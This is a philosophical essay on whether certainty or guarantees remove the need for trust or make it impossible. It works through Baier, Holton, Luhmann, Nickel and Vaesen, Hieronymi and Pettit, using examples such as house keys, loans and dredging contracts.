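# Trust, uncertainty and guarantees: whether certainty makes trust unnecessary

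## What do philosophers mean by trust?

On most philosophical accounts, trust is an attitude towards someone whom one depends on and who could let one down. People trust strangers as well as friends and doctors. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier pointed out that passengers fall asleep on trains beside people they have never met. She also complained of a "strange silence" about trust among moral philosophers, who had paid far more attention to contracts. The literature has grown since, much of it in response to her. One question it addresses is whether trust depends on uncertainty, in which case a guarantee of good conduct would make trust unnecessary.

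Suppose you go abroad for three weeks and leave your house key with a neighbour, who has agreed to water the plants. You are the truster and she is the trustee. You rely on her, in that you are planning on her coming in and have made no other arrangements for the plants. The key also lets her read your letters or empty your cupboards, so you are vulnerable to her, however unlikely she is to do either. She has discretion, because you have left her to judge how much water is enough and what to do about a leak under the sink. Her trustworthiness depends on whether she is in fact competent and willing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can exist without the other, since you might trust a neighbour who snoops or fail to trust one who never would.

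Variations on this case illustrate the remaining terms. You have certainty if you have no doubt that the plants will survive and your evidence warrants having none. An automatic watering system or insurance on the contents of the house is a guarantee, because it secures the outcome or covers the loss whether or not your neighbour cares about you. You have assurance if you expect her to behave because a camera in the hall would otherwise catch her. Philosophers call it therapeutic trust if you give the key to her teenage son, who has already lost two keys, in the hope that the responsibility will make him more careful.

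You might trust your neighbour with your plants but not with your daughter, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Trust in this sense relates a truster, a trustee and a task, which philosophers write as "A trusts B to do X". Baier replaces the task with a valued thing (A trusts B with C), which makes it easier to see how a trustee can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may have plenty of good will, but she has still gone beyond what the parents left in her care. Trustees are rarely just following a list of instructions, though. Baier argues that even a child sent to post a letter has some discretion, because if he finds the postbox sealed, his mother is trusting him to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge.

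Some trust seems not to be about doing any particular thing. Paul Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of what she is to do, and concludes that the two-place form, "A trusts B", is the basic one. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, pointing out that hardly anyone thinks Antony's love for Cleopatra is fundamentally a matter of loving her for something in particular. Most of the literature still starts from the three-place form, "A trusts B to do X". Tallant (2022), for instance, builds his theory around it in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*. The three-place form also suits questions about guarantees, since a guarantee usually secures a particular outcome rather than a person as a whole.

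### Trusting and relying

On Richard Holton's 1994 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, to rely on something happening is to plan on it, to "work around the supposition that it will" happen. A person can do this while doubting that it will. For example, you can leave for the airport with no back-up arrangement for your plants and still think there is a fair chance that your neighbour will forget to water them. The account therefore leaves room for vulnerability. If people relied only on what they believed would happen, there would be little room for it, because someone who simply believes that her plants will get their water does not see herself as exposed. Holton's account also allows for reliance without any doubt, as when you plan on the sun coming up tomorrow.

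People also rely on a chair to hold or the weather not to turn, but most philosophers deny that this is trust. Baier's distinction is that someone you trust can betray you, or at least let you down, while a person or thing you merely rely on can only disappoint you. Her example is Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. If he had agreed to wake one of them for the early coach, sleeping in would have let that neighbour down.

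The same test separates two ways of depending on people. Baier observes that after someone poisons food on a shop's shelves, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They then rely on the security guards to frighten off poisoners and no longer trust their fellow shoppers. Reliance and trust are often mixed. A customer can rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. In *Trust*, a pair of lectures, Baier (1991) added the case of a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has spies, and he knows it. She may be right about what he will do, but she is depending on her threat, which is assurance in the sense given above.

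The betrayal test does not fit therapeutic trust very well. Parents who lend the car to an unreliable teenager, half expecting him to abuse the favour, will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed when he does. Faulkner also recognises a thinner kind of trust, "predictive trust", which consists of relying on someone and believing that she will come through. Disappointment is the fitting response when such a prediction fails, so the test would exclude something Faulkner counts as genuine trust. Baier's test picks out the thicker kind, in which the truster expects something *of* the trustee, and most of the philosophical argument concerns this kind.

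Treating trust as reliance plus something else raises a further puzzle. As *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out, reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. If everyone else in the street is away, you have a good reason to rely on the one neighbour who is at home, but no reason to trust her. Kelsall concludes that trust does not require reliance, and proposes that to trust someone is roughly to believe that *if* you relied on her to keep a commitment, she would keep it. This would explain how you can trust a neighbour to whom you have never given a key. It is a minority view, and most of the positions below assume that the truster is relying on someone.

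As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. "Accepted" can mislead, because Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, denied that trust has to begin with a voluntary act, such as accepting an offer of marriage, or that the truster has to picture a betrayal. You may have been leaving keys with this neighbour for years without thinking about it. "Not expected" means that the truster is confident. "Possible" is harder to interpret. It could mean that there is a real chance of ill will, or only that the trustee is in a position to act on ill will if she had any.

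Baier argues that people accept being vulnerable because nobody can look after everything she cares about alone, and whoever is well placed to look after a thing is also well placed to damage it. Your neighbour cannot water your plants unless she can get into your house. Giving her discretion increases your exposure, because it makes bad behaviour easier to hide. If your orchid dies, she can tell you that it had a fungus, and you may go on trusting her. Baier thought the special danger of trust was that the truster may not yet have noticed the harm. She also thought that this danger comes with the benefit of trust. If a friend sets up a standing order to send you the same flowers every birthday, he removes the risk of forgetting, but he also stops judging what you might like this year. In her view, it would be ironic at best to say that you trust him to remember.

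### What trust adds to reliance

On the thinnest accounts, trust adds only a favourable estimate of the odds. Karen Jones called these "risk-assessment views". Diego Gambetta, in a passage that *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes, defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent will perform some action, judged before the truster can monitor it. Russell Hardin explained why the estimate might be favourable. The trustee wants to keep her relationship with you going, so she counts your interests among her own. On these views, the truster is vulnerable to a bad outcome, whatever its cause. For Hardin in particular, the truster is vulnerable to a change in the trustee's interests, such as your neighbour's deciding to move away. Motives matter only as far as they affect the odds. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, illustrates this with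 a game in which Francesca can give George $20, George can turn it into $80, and he alone decides whether to give any back. She hands over the money because she guesses that George takes her for an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would say that she does not trust him, but someone who goes by the estimate alone has no reason to deny that she does.

For Baier, trust also involves depending on the trustee's good will, which makes the truster vulnerable to its limits. Suppose you find out that your neighbour has watered your plants on schedule for years because she was afraid of you, and that she disliked you throughout. She did everything you were relying on her to do, but you were wrong about her attitude, and on a goodwill account you had been depending on that attitude.

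Holton and Margaret Urban Walker appeal to a normative expectation, which differs from a prediction. If you expect your neighbour to water your plants in this sense, you hold her responsible if she doesn't. Holton calls this reliance from a "participant stance", the stance from which people feel resentment and gratitude towards each other and not only annoyance or relief. The truster is vulnerable to being wronged, as well as to being left worse off. A careless neighbour can wrong you in a way that a burst pipe can't, even if the pipe does more damage to your floor.

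Katherine Hawley defines trust by commitment rather than by motives or feelings. On her account, you trust someone to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, and you eat what he leaves. You rely on his leftovers, but if he brings less one day you have no complaint. If the two of you eat together regularly, and he has told you his plans for tomorrow's lunch and heard you say how much you look forward to it, you may reasonably feel betrayed when he turns up with nothing. On this view, trust makes you vulnerable to a broken commitment, so a neighbour who keeps her word grudgingly has not betrayed you, whereas Baier would say that she had fallen short of what you trusted her for.

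### Three meanings of "uncertainty"

These accounts differ on what the truster is exposed to, so the claim that trust involves uncertainty can mean at least three different things.

One kind of risk is probabilistic, meaning that on the truster's evidence there is a chance above zero that the trustee will fail. Say your neighbour has looked after your house on sixty trips and forgotten the plants on three of them. With nothing else to go on, you might put the chance of a lapse at 1 in 20. This kind of risk fits naturally into a calculation. James Coleman, a sociologist whose view Nickel defends in part, thought of trust as a disposition to rely on someone when the expected gains justify the possible losses. Suppose you gain *G* if your neighbour does the job, lose *L* if she doesn't, and think she will do it with probability *p*. Relying on her is worthwhile when the expected gain, *pG*,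 is greater than the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, *p* has to be above 0.9. You estimate *p* at 0.95 from her record, so relying on her is worthwhile.

Vulnerability to a free agent is a matter of that agent's power, which no probability measures. Suppose the chance that your boiler fails while you are away is also 1 in 20. Nobody has to refrain from anything for the boiler to keep working, whereas your neighbour could walk in tonight and do as she pleased. A longer record of good conduct would lower the risk, perhaps to a negligible level, but you would remain vulnerable until you got the key back or changed the lock. Baier seems to have had this power in mind when she wrote "possible", since she says that a person who knowingly trusts is aware that others *could* harm her and confident that they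 will not. In her 1991 lectures she describes trust more explicitly as accepted vulnerability to another's "power to harm". But she also writes of trusters who judge that they are taking "a good risk", which sounds more like odds, and it is not entirely clear from her text whether trust requires the power to harm or a probability of harm. Much of the dispute over whether certainty rules out trust depends on the answer.

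The remaining sense is ignorance that the truster cannot turn into a probability. Nickel retells how the French explorer La Salle arrived at an Illinois settlement of about eighty wigwams. His eight canoes drifted into the middle of it with the men holding their weapons ready. The Illinois chiefs held out a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that signals peace, and La Salle held out another. Soon the French were sitting in the camp and their hosts were feeding them by hand. The two parties had never met and shared almost no customs, so neither had a record like the sixty trips from which to predict what the other would do. Nickel argues that this can count as trust on the thinner accounts, but not easily on the more demanding ones. It is also a good example of people accepting vulnerability when they have hardly anything to base an estimate on.

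Some would deny that ignorance is a separate category. Dominic Furlong describes an approach in economics on which people can assign a subjective probability to any future event, and that probability captures every belief that bears on the decision. On that approach, La Salle had a probability, though a badly informed one, and ignorance is risk judged on poor evidence. Furlong contrasts this with the assumption that some calculations are too hard for people even when they have the information, in which case trust cannot simply be the result of a calculation.

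The difference shows when the truster learns more. You might give your key to a neighbour who moved in last week, because there was no one else to ask, and then discover that she has twice robbed people she was house-sitting for. You are now much less ignorant, the risk is higher than you would have guessed, and she is just as able to get into your house as before.

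## Why would a guarantee make trust unnecessary?

Carolyn McLeod writes in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust that trusting people involves the risk that they will not come through for us, because if we had some guarantee that they would, "then we would have no need to trust them". This is easy to accept in cases like the house key one. If you install an automatic watering system, you can go away for three weeks without having to judge whether your neighbour is trustworthy.

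With its premises written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. You need to trust someone to do something only if you have no other sensible way of relying on the outcome.
2. You do have another sensible way of relying on the outcome if something other than that person's good will secures it, or covers your loss if it fails.
3. A guarantee is something of that kind.
4. So if you have a guarantee, you do not need to trust.

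The third premise is true by definition. The second is hard to dispute as long as the guarantee holds, though you may then have to trust whoever provides it. The first is more doubtful, because people can need trust for purposes other than securing the outcome. Parents who put a tracker in the family car can know where it is without trusting their son. But if they want him to learn to look after the car without a tracker, they may still have to trust him. So the argument supports only the claim that trust is unnecessary for securing the outcome, which is probably all McLeod means.

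### Not needed, not possible, not worth having

If a guarantee makes trust unnecessary, it doesn't follow that you cannot trust when you have one, or that trust then has no value, though people often confuse these claims. You don't need an umbrella on a dry day, but you can still carry one and might find it useful as a walking stick. McLeod's sentence comes close to the mistake, since she gives the lack of need as a reason for thinking that trust involves risk. On its own, that would be like arguing that carrying an umbrella involves rain because nobody needs one when it is dry.

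To conclude that a guarantee makes trust impossible, you need a further premise, that you can trust someone to do something only if you are vulnerable to her failing to do it. McLeod accepts a premise like this, since she holds that trusting someone requires accepting some vulnerability or risk. Robbins (2016) goes further and defines trust as a belief about someone's trustworthiness that arises "under conditions of unknown outcomes". That definition rules out trust when the outcome is guaranteed, but only by restricting how the word is used. Suppose you lend money to a friend and then learn that his father has agreed to cover the debt. You would have to stop saying that you trust your friend to repay you, but you still wouldn't know whether your attitude to him had changed.

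Being "exposed" must mean either that, for all you know, the trustee will fail you, or that she could fail you if she chose. It can't mean that she is in fact likely to fail. McLeod calls trust well-grounded when the trustee really is trustworthy, and says that such trust eliminates the danger altogether. If trust required real danger, nobody could trust a wholly trustworthy person. Some philosophers think that the trustee's power to fail you is enough exposure for trust, in which case you could trust a friend even if you were certain what she would do.

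The claim that trust has no value under a guarantee needs a different extra premise, that trust is valuable only for what it lets people do despite the risk. Some economists come near to saying this. According to Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, Edward Lorenz compares the costs of doing business to friction and trust to a lubricant, because people who trust each other can spend less on monitoring and enforcement. On this analogy, trust would be of no use if there were no such costs. But real guarantees usually cost something, and as long as they do, trust is worth having for what it saves. McLeod also allows that trust may be valuable in itself. If it is, even a free guarantee would not make it worthless.

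### Where the argument comes from

Georg Simmel, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, made this argument before most of the philosophy of trust was written. In the chapter *Types of Social Relationships by Degrees of Reciprocal Knowledge of Their Participants*, he described confidence in another person as a hypothesis about that person's future behaviour that is certain enough to act on. This confidence lies somewhere between knowledge and ignorance. "The person who knows completely need not trust," Simmel wrote, and someone who knows nothing has no rational grounds for trusting. How much you have to know depends on what you are doing together. A grain merchant only needs to know whether his customer can pay, but if he takes the man on as a partner, he has to know whether he is decent and whether his temperament is daring or hesitant.

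Simmel's sentence is about whether trust is needed, but because he places confidence between knowledge and ignorance, complete knowledge would also exclude it by definition. He thought some safeguards leave room for confidence. In his view, institutions and public opinion had become so reliable that modern merchants could do business knowing only a few external facts about each other, and he still called this confidence. He also distinguished another kind, close to religious faith, that does not depend on knowledge at all.

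Simmel's German word, *Vertrauen*, can mean either confidence or trust. Niklas Luhmann (2000) separated the two in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*. You have confidence when you go for a Sunday walk and ignore the small chance that a car will leave the road and hit you. You are not choosing between alternatives, and if one does hit you, you will blame something outside yourself. Trust involves a choice that you could have avoided, such as hiring a babysitter and leaving him alone in your flat. If he turns out badly, you will regret hiring him. Luhmann insists that the difference lies in whether the disappointment depends on something you decided to do, not in how probable it is.

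On this account, a guarantee affects trust by removing the occasion for regret. Luhmann is inconsistent about what follows from that. He writes that trust is "only possible" where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage you seek, but two sentences later he says it is "only required" if a bad outcome would make you regret your action. His argument about regret supports the second claim better than the first. He also describes trust turning back into confidence, as when voters come to think that they can't influence politics through the ballot. A guarantee that everyone takes for granted could have the same effect. People would still depend on each other, but they would no longer think that they were taking a risk or that they had chosen to do so.

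The economist Partha Dasgupta and the sociologist Diego Gambetta were more interested in what the other person is free to do. Furlong reports that Dasgupta left out uses such as "I trust your family is well", because the speaker is not taking any risky action. For Dasgupta, trust matters when you have to act before you can monitor what someone else does. He added that you need to know about the circumstances as well as the person's character, because even a trustworthy person may let you down if the incentives are wrong. For Gambetta, trust matters when others can defect by taking the benefits of cooperating and then breaking their side of the bargain. He called trust "a device for coping with the freedom of others", a phrase quoted in Allegra Lab's *Trust a pragmatics of social life*.

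If you could watch everything the other person did, or if he had no way of defecting, you would not need to trust him. Furlong describes the extreme case from economic theory, a perfectly competitive market in which everyone has perfect information. Dishonest traders would never get an opportunity there, so the question of trust or distrust does not arise. The truster must also have some freedom. Lorenz observes that people with no alternative say things like "I have no choice but to trust this person", but he thinks we can explain what they do without invoking trust.

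John Dunn (2000), in *Trust and Political Agency*, a chapter in a volume that Gambetta edited, also describes trust as a policy for handling other people's freedom, but he says it is a passion as well. As a policy, trust is a way of coping with uncertainty over time, so it has no use once the uncertainty has gone. A passion can continue after it stops being useful. You might well still feel trust towards your neighbour after the watering system is in, and if so, the guarantee has made your trust unnecessary but not impossible.

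### Trust as a bet

The claim that a guarantee removes the need for trust is easiest to state precisely if trust is a kind of gamble. Nickel and Vaesen (2012) discuss a family of theories that treat it this way in *Risk and Trust*, and quote the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's definition of trust as "a bet about the future contingent actions of others". Their example is Q, who runs a protest group under a repressive government and is deciding whether to invite Ron to join. Ron will be a great help if he is trustworthy, but if he isn't, Q could go to prison.

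In the house-key case, relying on the neighbour paid when the expected gain, *pG*, was greater than the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*. Provided that *p* is less than 1, you can divide both sides by (1 − *p*)*G* to put the same condition in the form of betting odds:

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*.

The odds that the trustee performs have to be better than the ratio of your possible loss to your possible gain.

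Say a colleague asks to borrow 100 and offers to pay back 110 in a year. You gain 10 if he repays and lose 100 if he doesn't, so you can expect to gain from the loan only if *p*, the probability that he repays, is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If you put *p* at 0.95, you can expect to gain 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. If you put it at 0.9, you can expect to lose 1. If you could earn a safe return of 2 at the bank instead, *p* has to be above about 0.93 for the loan to have the higher expected return.

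Luhmann's condition, that the possible damage may be greater than the advantage, means here that *L* is greater than *G*, so you need better than even odds to go ahead. He thought that when *L* is not greater than *G* you would go ahead anyway, as a matter of calculation, but that also depends on the odds. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 10, you should still refuse someone whose chance of performing is below 1 in 11.

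The formula also helps explain Nickel and Vaesen's observation that trust is harder to justify when more is at stake. If Ron's betrayal would harm Q a hundred times as much as his help would benefit her, she needs *p* to be above 0.99. They add that high stakes can lower *p* itself, since people in Q's country take a much greater personal risk by joining a protest group and so have more reason to let her down. Similarly, a colleague who would never cheat you out of a loan of 100 might consider it if the loan were 100,000.

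A bigger difficulty is that people seldom know *p*. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg argue that trust involves uncertainty rather than risk, because the truster can only roughly estimate how likely the other person is to reciprocate. Nickel and Vaesen illustrate the same distinction with poker. You can calculate the chance that your hand will lose if the game is fair, but you may have no idea how likely the game is to be fair. If you can only estimate that *p* for your colleague is between 0.85 and 0.97, you can't use the formula to decide whether to lend, because the threshold of 0.91 falls inside that range. A guarantee is especially useful here because it lets you lend without first working out how far to trust him.

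As *p* approaches 1, the odds grow without limit and eventually exceed any ratio of loss to gain. If you are certain that your colleague will repay, lending is worthwhile however much you would lose if he didn't, so you can stop weighing the loss. But the change is gradual, with your expected gain rising from 9.89 when *p* is 0.999 to 10 when *p* is 1. If trust were only a high estimate of someone's reliability, certainty would seem to be the greatest possible trust rather than the absence of trust. Someone who treats trust as a bet and also thinks that certainty excludes trust has to add a condition, such as that a bet must be one you could lose, or Gambetta's requirement that the other person be free to defect.

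### Three guarantees for one loan

There are at least three ways to make this loan safe. The simplest to imagine is proof that your colleague will repay. Nobody has strict proof of what someone else will do in a year's time, but suppose your evidence leaves no room for doubt. This sets *p* at 1 and changes nothing else. He still decides on the day whether to send the money, and you would still be 100 worse off if he kept it.

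With an automatic debit, his bank sets 110 aside and transfers it to you on the due date, and he can't cancel the transfer. This removes his discretion. It also removes your doubt once you hear about it. If nobody tells you, the debit works just as well, but you would still wonder whether he was going to repay you, and perhaps trust him to, even though he no longer had a choice.

With insurance, he can still default and you still don't know whether he will. Suppose a policy costs 6 and refunds the 100 if he defaults. You end up 4 ahead if he repays and 6 behind if he doesn't, so lending is now worthwhile if *p* is above 0.6, rather than 0.91. If the policy also covers the interest at the same price, you finish 4 ahead whatever he does, so *p* no longer affects your decision and you have no stake in his behaviour. Relying on insurance instead of trust can cost you money, however. At a *p*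 of 0.95, the policy that covers only the 100 leaves you with an expected gain of 3.5, compared with 4.5 if you are willing to lend uninsured.

You do not need to trust your colleague to make the loan if you have the debit or full insurance. Whether proof also makes trust unnecessary depends on what the proof consists of. If you are certain he will repay because you know how honest he is, you still depend on his good will, and you do not have a guarantee in the sense used in the argument's premises. It would be odd to tell a lender that he need not trust a borrower because he is so sure the borrower deserves trust. Simmel's remark about the person who knows completely does not distinguish this case from one in which the lender knows that the borrower has no choice but to repay.

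The claim that trust becomes impossible is most plausible for the debit. Your colleague can't default, so there seems to be nothing left to trust him to do about repaying. But you might still be trusting him to spend the money on his daughter's school trip, as he said he would. The claim is least plausible for insurance. If he could repay you and chooses not to, the insurer covers your loss, but you may still feel betrayed. On Hawley's account you could be right to, because he broke a commitment to you. Luhmann's condition for trust has gone, or mostly gone, because you have little reason to regret the loan. Gambetta's condition still holds, because your colleague is as free to default as before.

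### The dredging company

Nickel and Vaesen give a more realistic example, in which knowledge and control come in degrees. Suppose you are considering hiring a firm called WDC to dredge a harbour. Dredged material can expose living things to contaminants, and a handbook of dredging engineering warns that estimates of this danger have been highly uncertain. You could study the risks and decide how to deal with them yourself. Or you could count on WDC to know the right methods and follow the rules, because it has a good reputation that it wants to keep and because regulators oversee the industry. Nickel and Vaesen regard these as two ways of deciding whether to rely on WDC. If one isn't possible, because you can't quantify the risks or know nothing about the company, you can try the other.

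They then consider ways you could depend less on WDC. You could choose the dredging methods yourself, or buy insurance so that your welfare depends less on whether the company does the work well. You could also investigate its whole history and monitor each stage of the dredging, so that you no longer have to take its word for so much. Nickel and Vaesen conclude that greater knowledge and control make you more independent and less vulnerable, so you have less need to trust.

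This example is good support for the claim that guarantees make trust less necessary, though it stops well short of a complete guarantee. It gives weaker support to the claim that they make trust impossible. Nickel and Vaesen hedge here, saying that after all these steps it might be appropriate to remark that you do not *fully trust* WDC, "or at any rate" that you do not *need* to trust it as much. They conclude that your "(need for) trust" decreases. The words in brackets change the subject from how much trust you have to how much trust the situation calls for. A client who monitors every stage because her insurer requires it may think as highly of WDC as before.

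The investigation is a particularly awkward case because Nickel and Vaesen count the company's reputation among your reasons for trusting it, but say that a detailed study of its past work reduces your trust. Yet a reputation is largely a summary of past work. If the study shows thirty years of careful dredging, you would seem to have better grounds for trusting WDC than when you relied on what people said. Nickel and Vaesen could reply that you are now relying on your own findings instead of the company's account of itself. That is a reason to say that you trust WDC less to tell you the truth about its methods, but you may trust it as much as ever to dredge the harbour.

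The example also depends on Nickel and Vaesen's broad definition of trust as a willingness to rely on a person or organisation, for whatever reason. Two of their reasons for relying on WDC are that regulators exist and that the company has a reputation to lose. Baier would probably call that relying on the firm's fear of the consequences. On her view, a client who hires WDC for those reasons alone already has assurance rather than trust before buying any insurance, so adding more safeguards would replace one kind of assurance with another.

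Trust can still be valuable in the example. Surveys, monitoring and insurance cost money, so a client who can sensibly do without them gets her harbour dredged for less.

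## Can we trust someone whose conduct is already certain?

People usually trust someone more as they become more confident in her. If you think there is a 60 per cent chance that a friend will keep a secret, you hardly trust her with it. At 90 per cent you trust her more, and at 99 per cent more still, so you might expect trust to be greatest at 100 per cent. But if trust requires risk, you would stop trusting her altogether at 100 per cent, because no risk would remain.

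The idea that certainty ends trust is coherent, because certainty does end some attitudes, such as suspicion. A detective's suspicion of the butler grows with the evidence, but once she has proof, she no longer suspects him, because she knows he is guilty. Trust is not obviously like suspicion, however. "I don't suspect that he did it, I know he did" is a natural thing to say. "I don't trust her to keep my secret, I know she will" is much odder, and might make a listener wonder whether you had some leverage over her.

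### Doubt as a lack of trust

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that doubt takes away from trust. In one of her examples, a woman and a man agree to meet for dinner, and she then learns that all his friends are going out that evening. She now doubts that he will come, but she goes to the restaurant anyway, and when he turns up she tells him how anxious she was. Hieronymi thinks he will be less impressed that she overcame her doubt than bothered that she had it. If he had stood her up several times before, people might well say that she had decided to trust him. Hieronymi thinks they would say so because this would then be the most anyone could reasonably expect of her.

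Hieronymi argues against Richard Holton's view that you can decide to trust people without believing that they will come through. Holton's example is the trust circle, a drama-class exercise in which you shut your eyes and fall backwards for the others to catch you. Hieronymi describes two people who might let themselves fall. One believes that the group will catch her. If she is still afraid, she can treat the fear as irrational and remind herself that people always catch each other in this game. The other has tried to decide whether the group will catch her and can't. Her fear matches her own assessment, so she needs some further reason to fall, such as not wanting to hurt the others' feelings. Hieronymi calls the believer's attitude full-fledged trust, and says that the doubter only *entrusts* herself to the group. Therapeutic trust would usually be entrusting in this sense.

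She then defends what she calls a purist's notion of trust, on which you trust someone to do something only to the extent that you "trustingly" believe she will do it. On a more liberal notion, you trust her to the extent that you risk betrayal. If you hand something precious to a person in whom you have little confidence, you trust her a great deal in the liberal sense and hardly at all in the purist's. This distinction largely explains the puzzle about confidence. Trust seems to grow and shrink at once if you use both notions together, because as you become surer of your friend, you believe in her more but risk less.

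Hieronymi's best evidence for the purist is a pair of cases in which you tell a friend a secret and she passes it on, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. In one case you had no doubts about her, and in the other you had doubts but told her because you thought friends ought to trust each other. The betrayal seems worse when you had no doubts, because you have lost your faith in her as well as the secret, and you can't console yourself that you knew you were taking a chance. Surprise might explain some of this, since rain also upsets people more when they were sure it would stay dry. But if doubt were part of trust, you would expect the person with no doubts to have less trust to betray, and that person seems to have more.

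Not every confident belief about a person is trust, though. Suppose a friend accused of an important mistake tells you she is innocent. If you treat her as innocent while keeping an open mind, you are giving her the benefit of the doubt, but she was asking you to believe her. If you believe her only because you have worked out that she is nearly always accurate, as you would believe a good thermometer, Hieronymi denies that you are trusting her. Even a trickster could believe someone on that basis. If you turned out to be wrong, you would be disappointed, but she would not have betrayed you.

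Hieronymi's suggestion about what makes a belief a trusting one, which she calls "very sketchy", starts from how people think about their own future. You might believe that you will be at a lecture tomorrow at noon. Normally you believe this because the topic looks interesting and the speaker is a friend, and you assume that you will act on those reasons. You don't normally treat your intention to go as evidence about yourself. You can think about another person in a similar way. You think she has a reason to tell you the truth, especially because you are relying on her, and you assume in the background that she is competent and well disposed. For Hieronymi, a belief that you reach this way is a trusting one.

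Hieronymi doesn't directly ask whether a trusting belief can be certain, but nothing in her account rules it out. She holds that all trust requires vulnerability to betrayal. This may only mean that *if* the other person let you down, she would have betrayed you, which can be true even if you have no doubts about her. So if Hieronymi is right, an argument that a guarantee rules out trust has to show that the guarantee removes vulnerability to betrayal, and not only doubt.

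### Pettit's two senses of risk

If you have no doubts about someone, it is not obvious what you are still vulnerable to. Philip Pettit gave an answer in his 1995 article *The Cunning of Trust*. McLeod names him as offering some opposition to the common view in a note to her sentence about guarantees (*Notes to Trust*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

He considers a bus driver and a friend, among others. A passenger depends on the driver to stop at red lights, and there is very little she can do about it. If she thinks about it at all, she probably thinks there is a small chance that the driver will be careless. You cannot imagine the friend failing you. Yet people trust friends like this if they trust anyone, and it would be strange to say that the passenger trusts a driver she has never met while you do not trust your oldest friend.

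Pettit concludes that "risk" has two senses. Trusting someone may involve no probabilistic risk, because you may give no weight to the possibility that she will fail you. But it always involves risk in the sense of vulnerability, because your welfare depends on someone who is free to decide what to do. In his objection, Pettit accepts that trust requires vulnerability, but denies that vulnerability requires a probability above zero that she will fail you.

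Suppose the neighbour who has your house key could steal £10,000 worth of your belongings. If you think the chance that she will is 1 in 1,000, your expected loss is £10. At 1 in a million, it is a penny. If you are certain that she won't steal anything, there is no probabilistic risk and your expected loss is zero. But in all three cases, she could still take £10,000 worth if she chose to.

Many definitions of trust are unclear about which sense they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that the truster must accept "some level of vulnerability or risk", without distinguishing the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a "non-negligible" vulnerability to betrayal, which excludes Pettit's friend if it refers to how likely betrayal is, but includes her if it refers to how much harm a betrayal would do. *Trust, Risk and Mere Vulnerability* (Jope 2025) is a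 recent contribution to the debate.

You might object that a power nobody is going to use hardly makes you vulnerable. Almost everyone you sit next to on a train is physically able to hurt you, and if that is enough, you are vulnerable to more or less everybody. I think Pettit's view can survive this objection, since he needs vulnerability only to be necessary for trust, not sufficient. You are not relying on most of the passengers for anything in particular, and you may have no attitude towards them at all.

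A friend can be free to fail you even if you can't imagine her doing so. "She couldn't do that to me" usually means that she never would, given her character, not that something would stop her if she tried. If her character made her less free, the most trustworthy people would be the least free, and it would be hard to say why anyone should thank them.

We can also be certain of what someone will do without being certain of their attitude. Hinchman (2017), in *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, describes two hikers, Andrew and Bernice. Andrew finds a leaf he likes and asks Bernice to carry it because his pack is full. In one version, she puts it in her pack, where it will probably come to no harm, while thinking that he is an idiot and that this will shut him up. Like the neighbour who waters your plants only because she is afraid of you, Bernice does the right thing with the wrong attitude.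 Hinchman argues that she may still betray Andrew's trust, even if he never finds out, because he was also trusting her to take his needs seriously.

If Hinchman is right, Andrew could be certain that the leaf will be safe and still be taking a probabilistic risk about Bernice. This would partly support the view that trust needs a chance of failure, because certainty about someone's *conduct* wouldn't remove every chance of betrayal. But it doesn't answer Pettit's example of a friend whose attitude and actions are both beyond doubt.

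In another version, Bernice rolls her eyes in disgust and packs the leaf with sarcastic care. Hinchman says that if Andrew thinks her contempt is genuine, he can rationally rely on her to keep the leaf safe but can't rationally trust her with it. Here, becoming surer about Bernice does take away Andrew's grounds for trust, but only because what he has become sure of is her contempt.

A narrower claim survives Pettit's objection. You can't trust someone to do something if a guarantee removes her power to do otherwise, as the automatic debit did with the loan. If the guarantee only removes your doubt, you may be able to trust her as much as before.

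### The onlooker's view of the risk

You could conclude that you cannot imagine a friend failing you, but in most friendships the question of whether he might never comes up. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg, in *Trust in Wittgenstein*, describe having a good friend to dinner. A philosopher might say that of course you trust him not to steal the family silver when you aren't looking. But if someone asked you in your own dining room whether you trusted him not to, you would be more likely to say "What do you mean?" and wonder whether they had heard something.

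From your point of view, you have not left your friend an opportunity to steal. Even if he were a locksmith, you wouldn't think you had left him one by failing to install safety locks. But if the silver does disappear, a police officer will note that you turned your back on a man who was standing next to it. An onlooker can see the risk, and so can you afterwards, but you did not see the evening as involving one. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg think this difference in perspective is often why people have a use for the word "trust".

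They therefore object to theories on which the truster is aware of a risk and decides it is worth taking. In their view, such theories describe "a kind of cheerful suspiciousness" instead of trust. One of their examples is Trudy Govier's view that people who trust are willing to go ahead "without a guarantee", even though betrayal is always possible. Govier says that a woman who lets a man help her carry packages across a busy street needs only slight trust in him, unless the packages are very valuable. This may be a sensible way to deal with a stranger, but most people don't think about a friend who comes to dinner this way.

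One could reply that your friend could steal the silver whether or not you think about it. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg answer that possibilities are not objects in the world. People bring them up for a reason, and saying that your friend might steal from you normally expresses distrust of him. This is a good point about conversation, but I am not convinced that it shows much about vulnerability. They accept that nothing physically prevents him from stealing. If vulnerability depends on what the other person has the power to do, as Pettit suggests, that is enough to make you vulnerable, even if saying so would express distrust.

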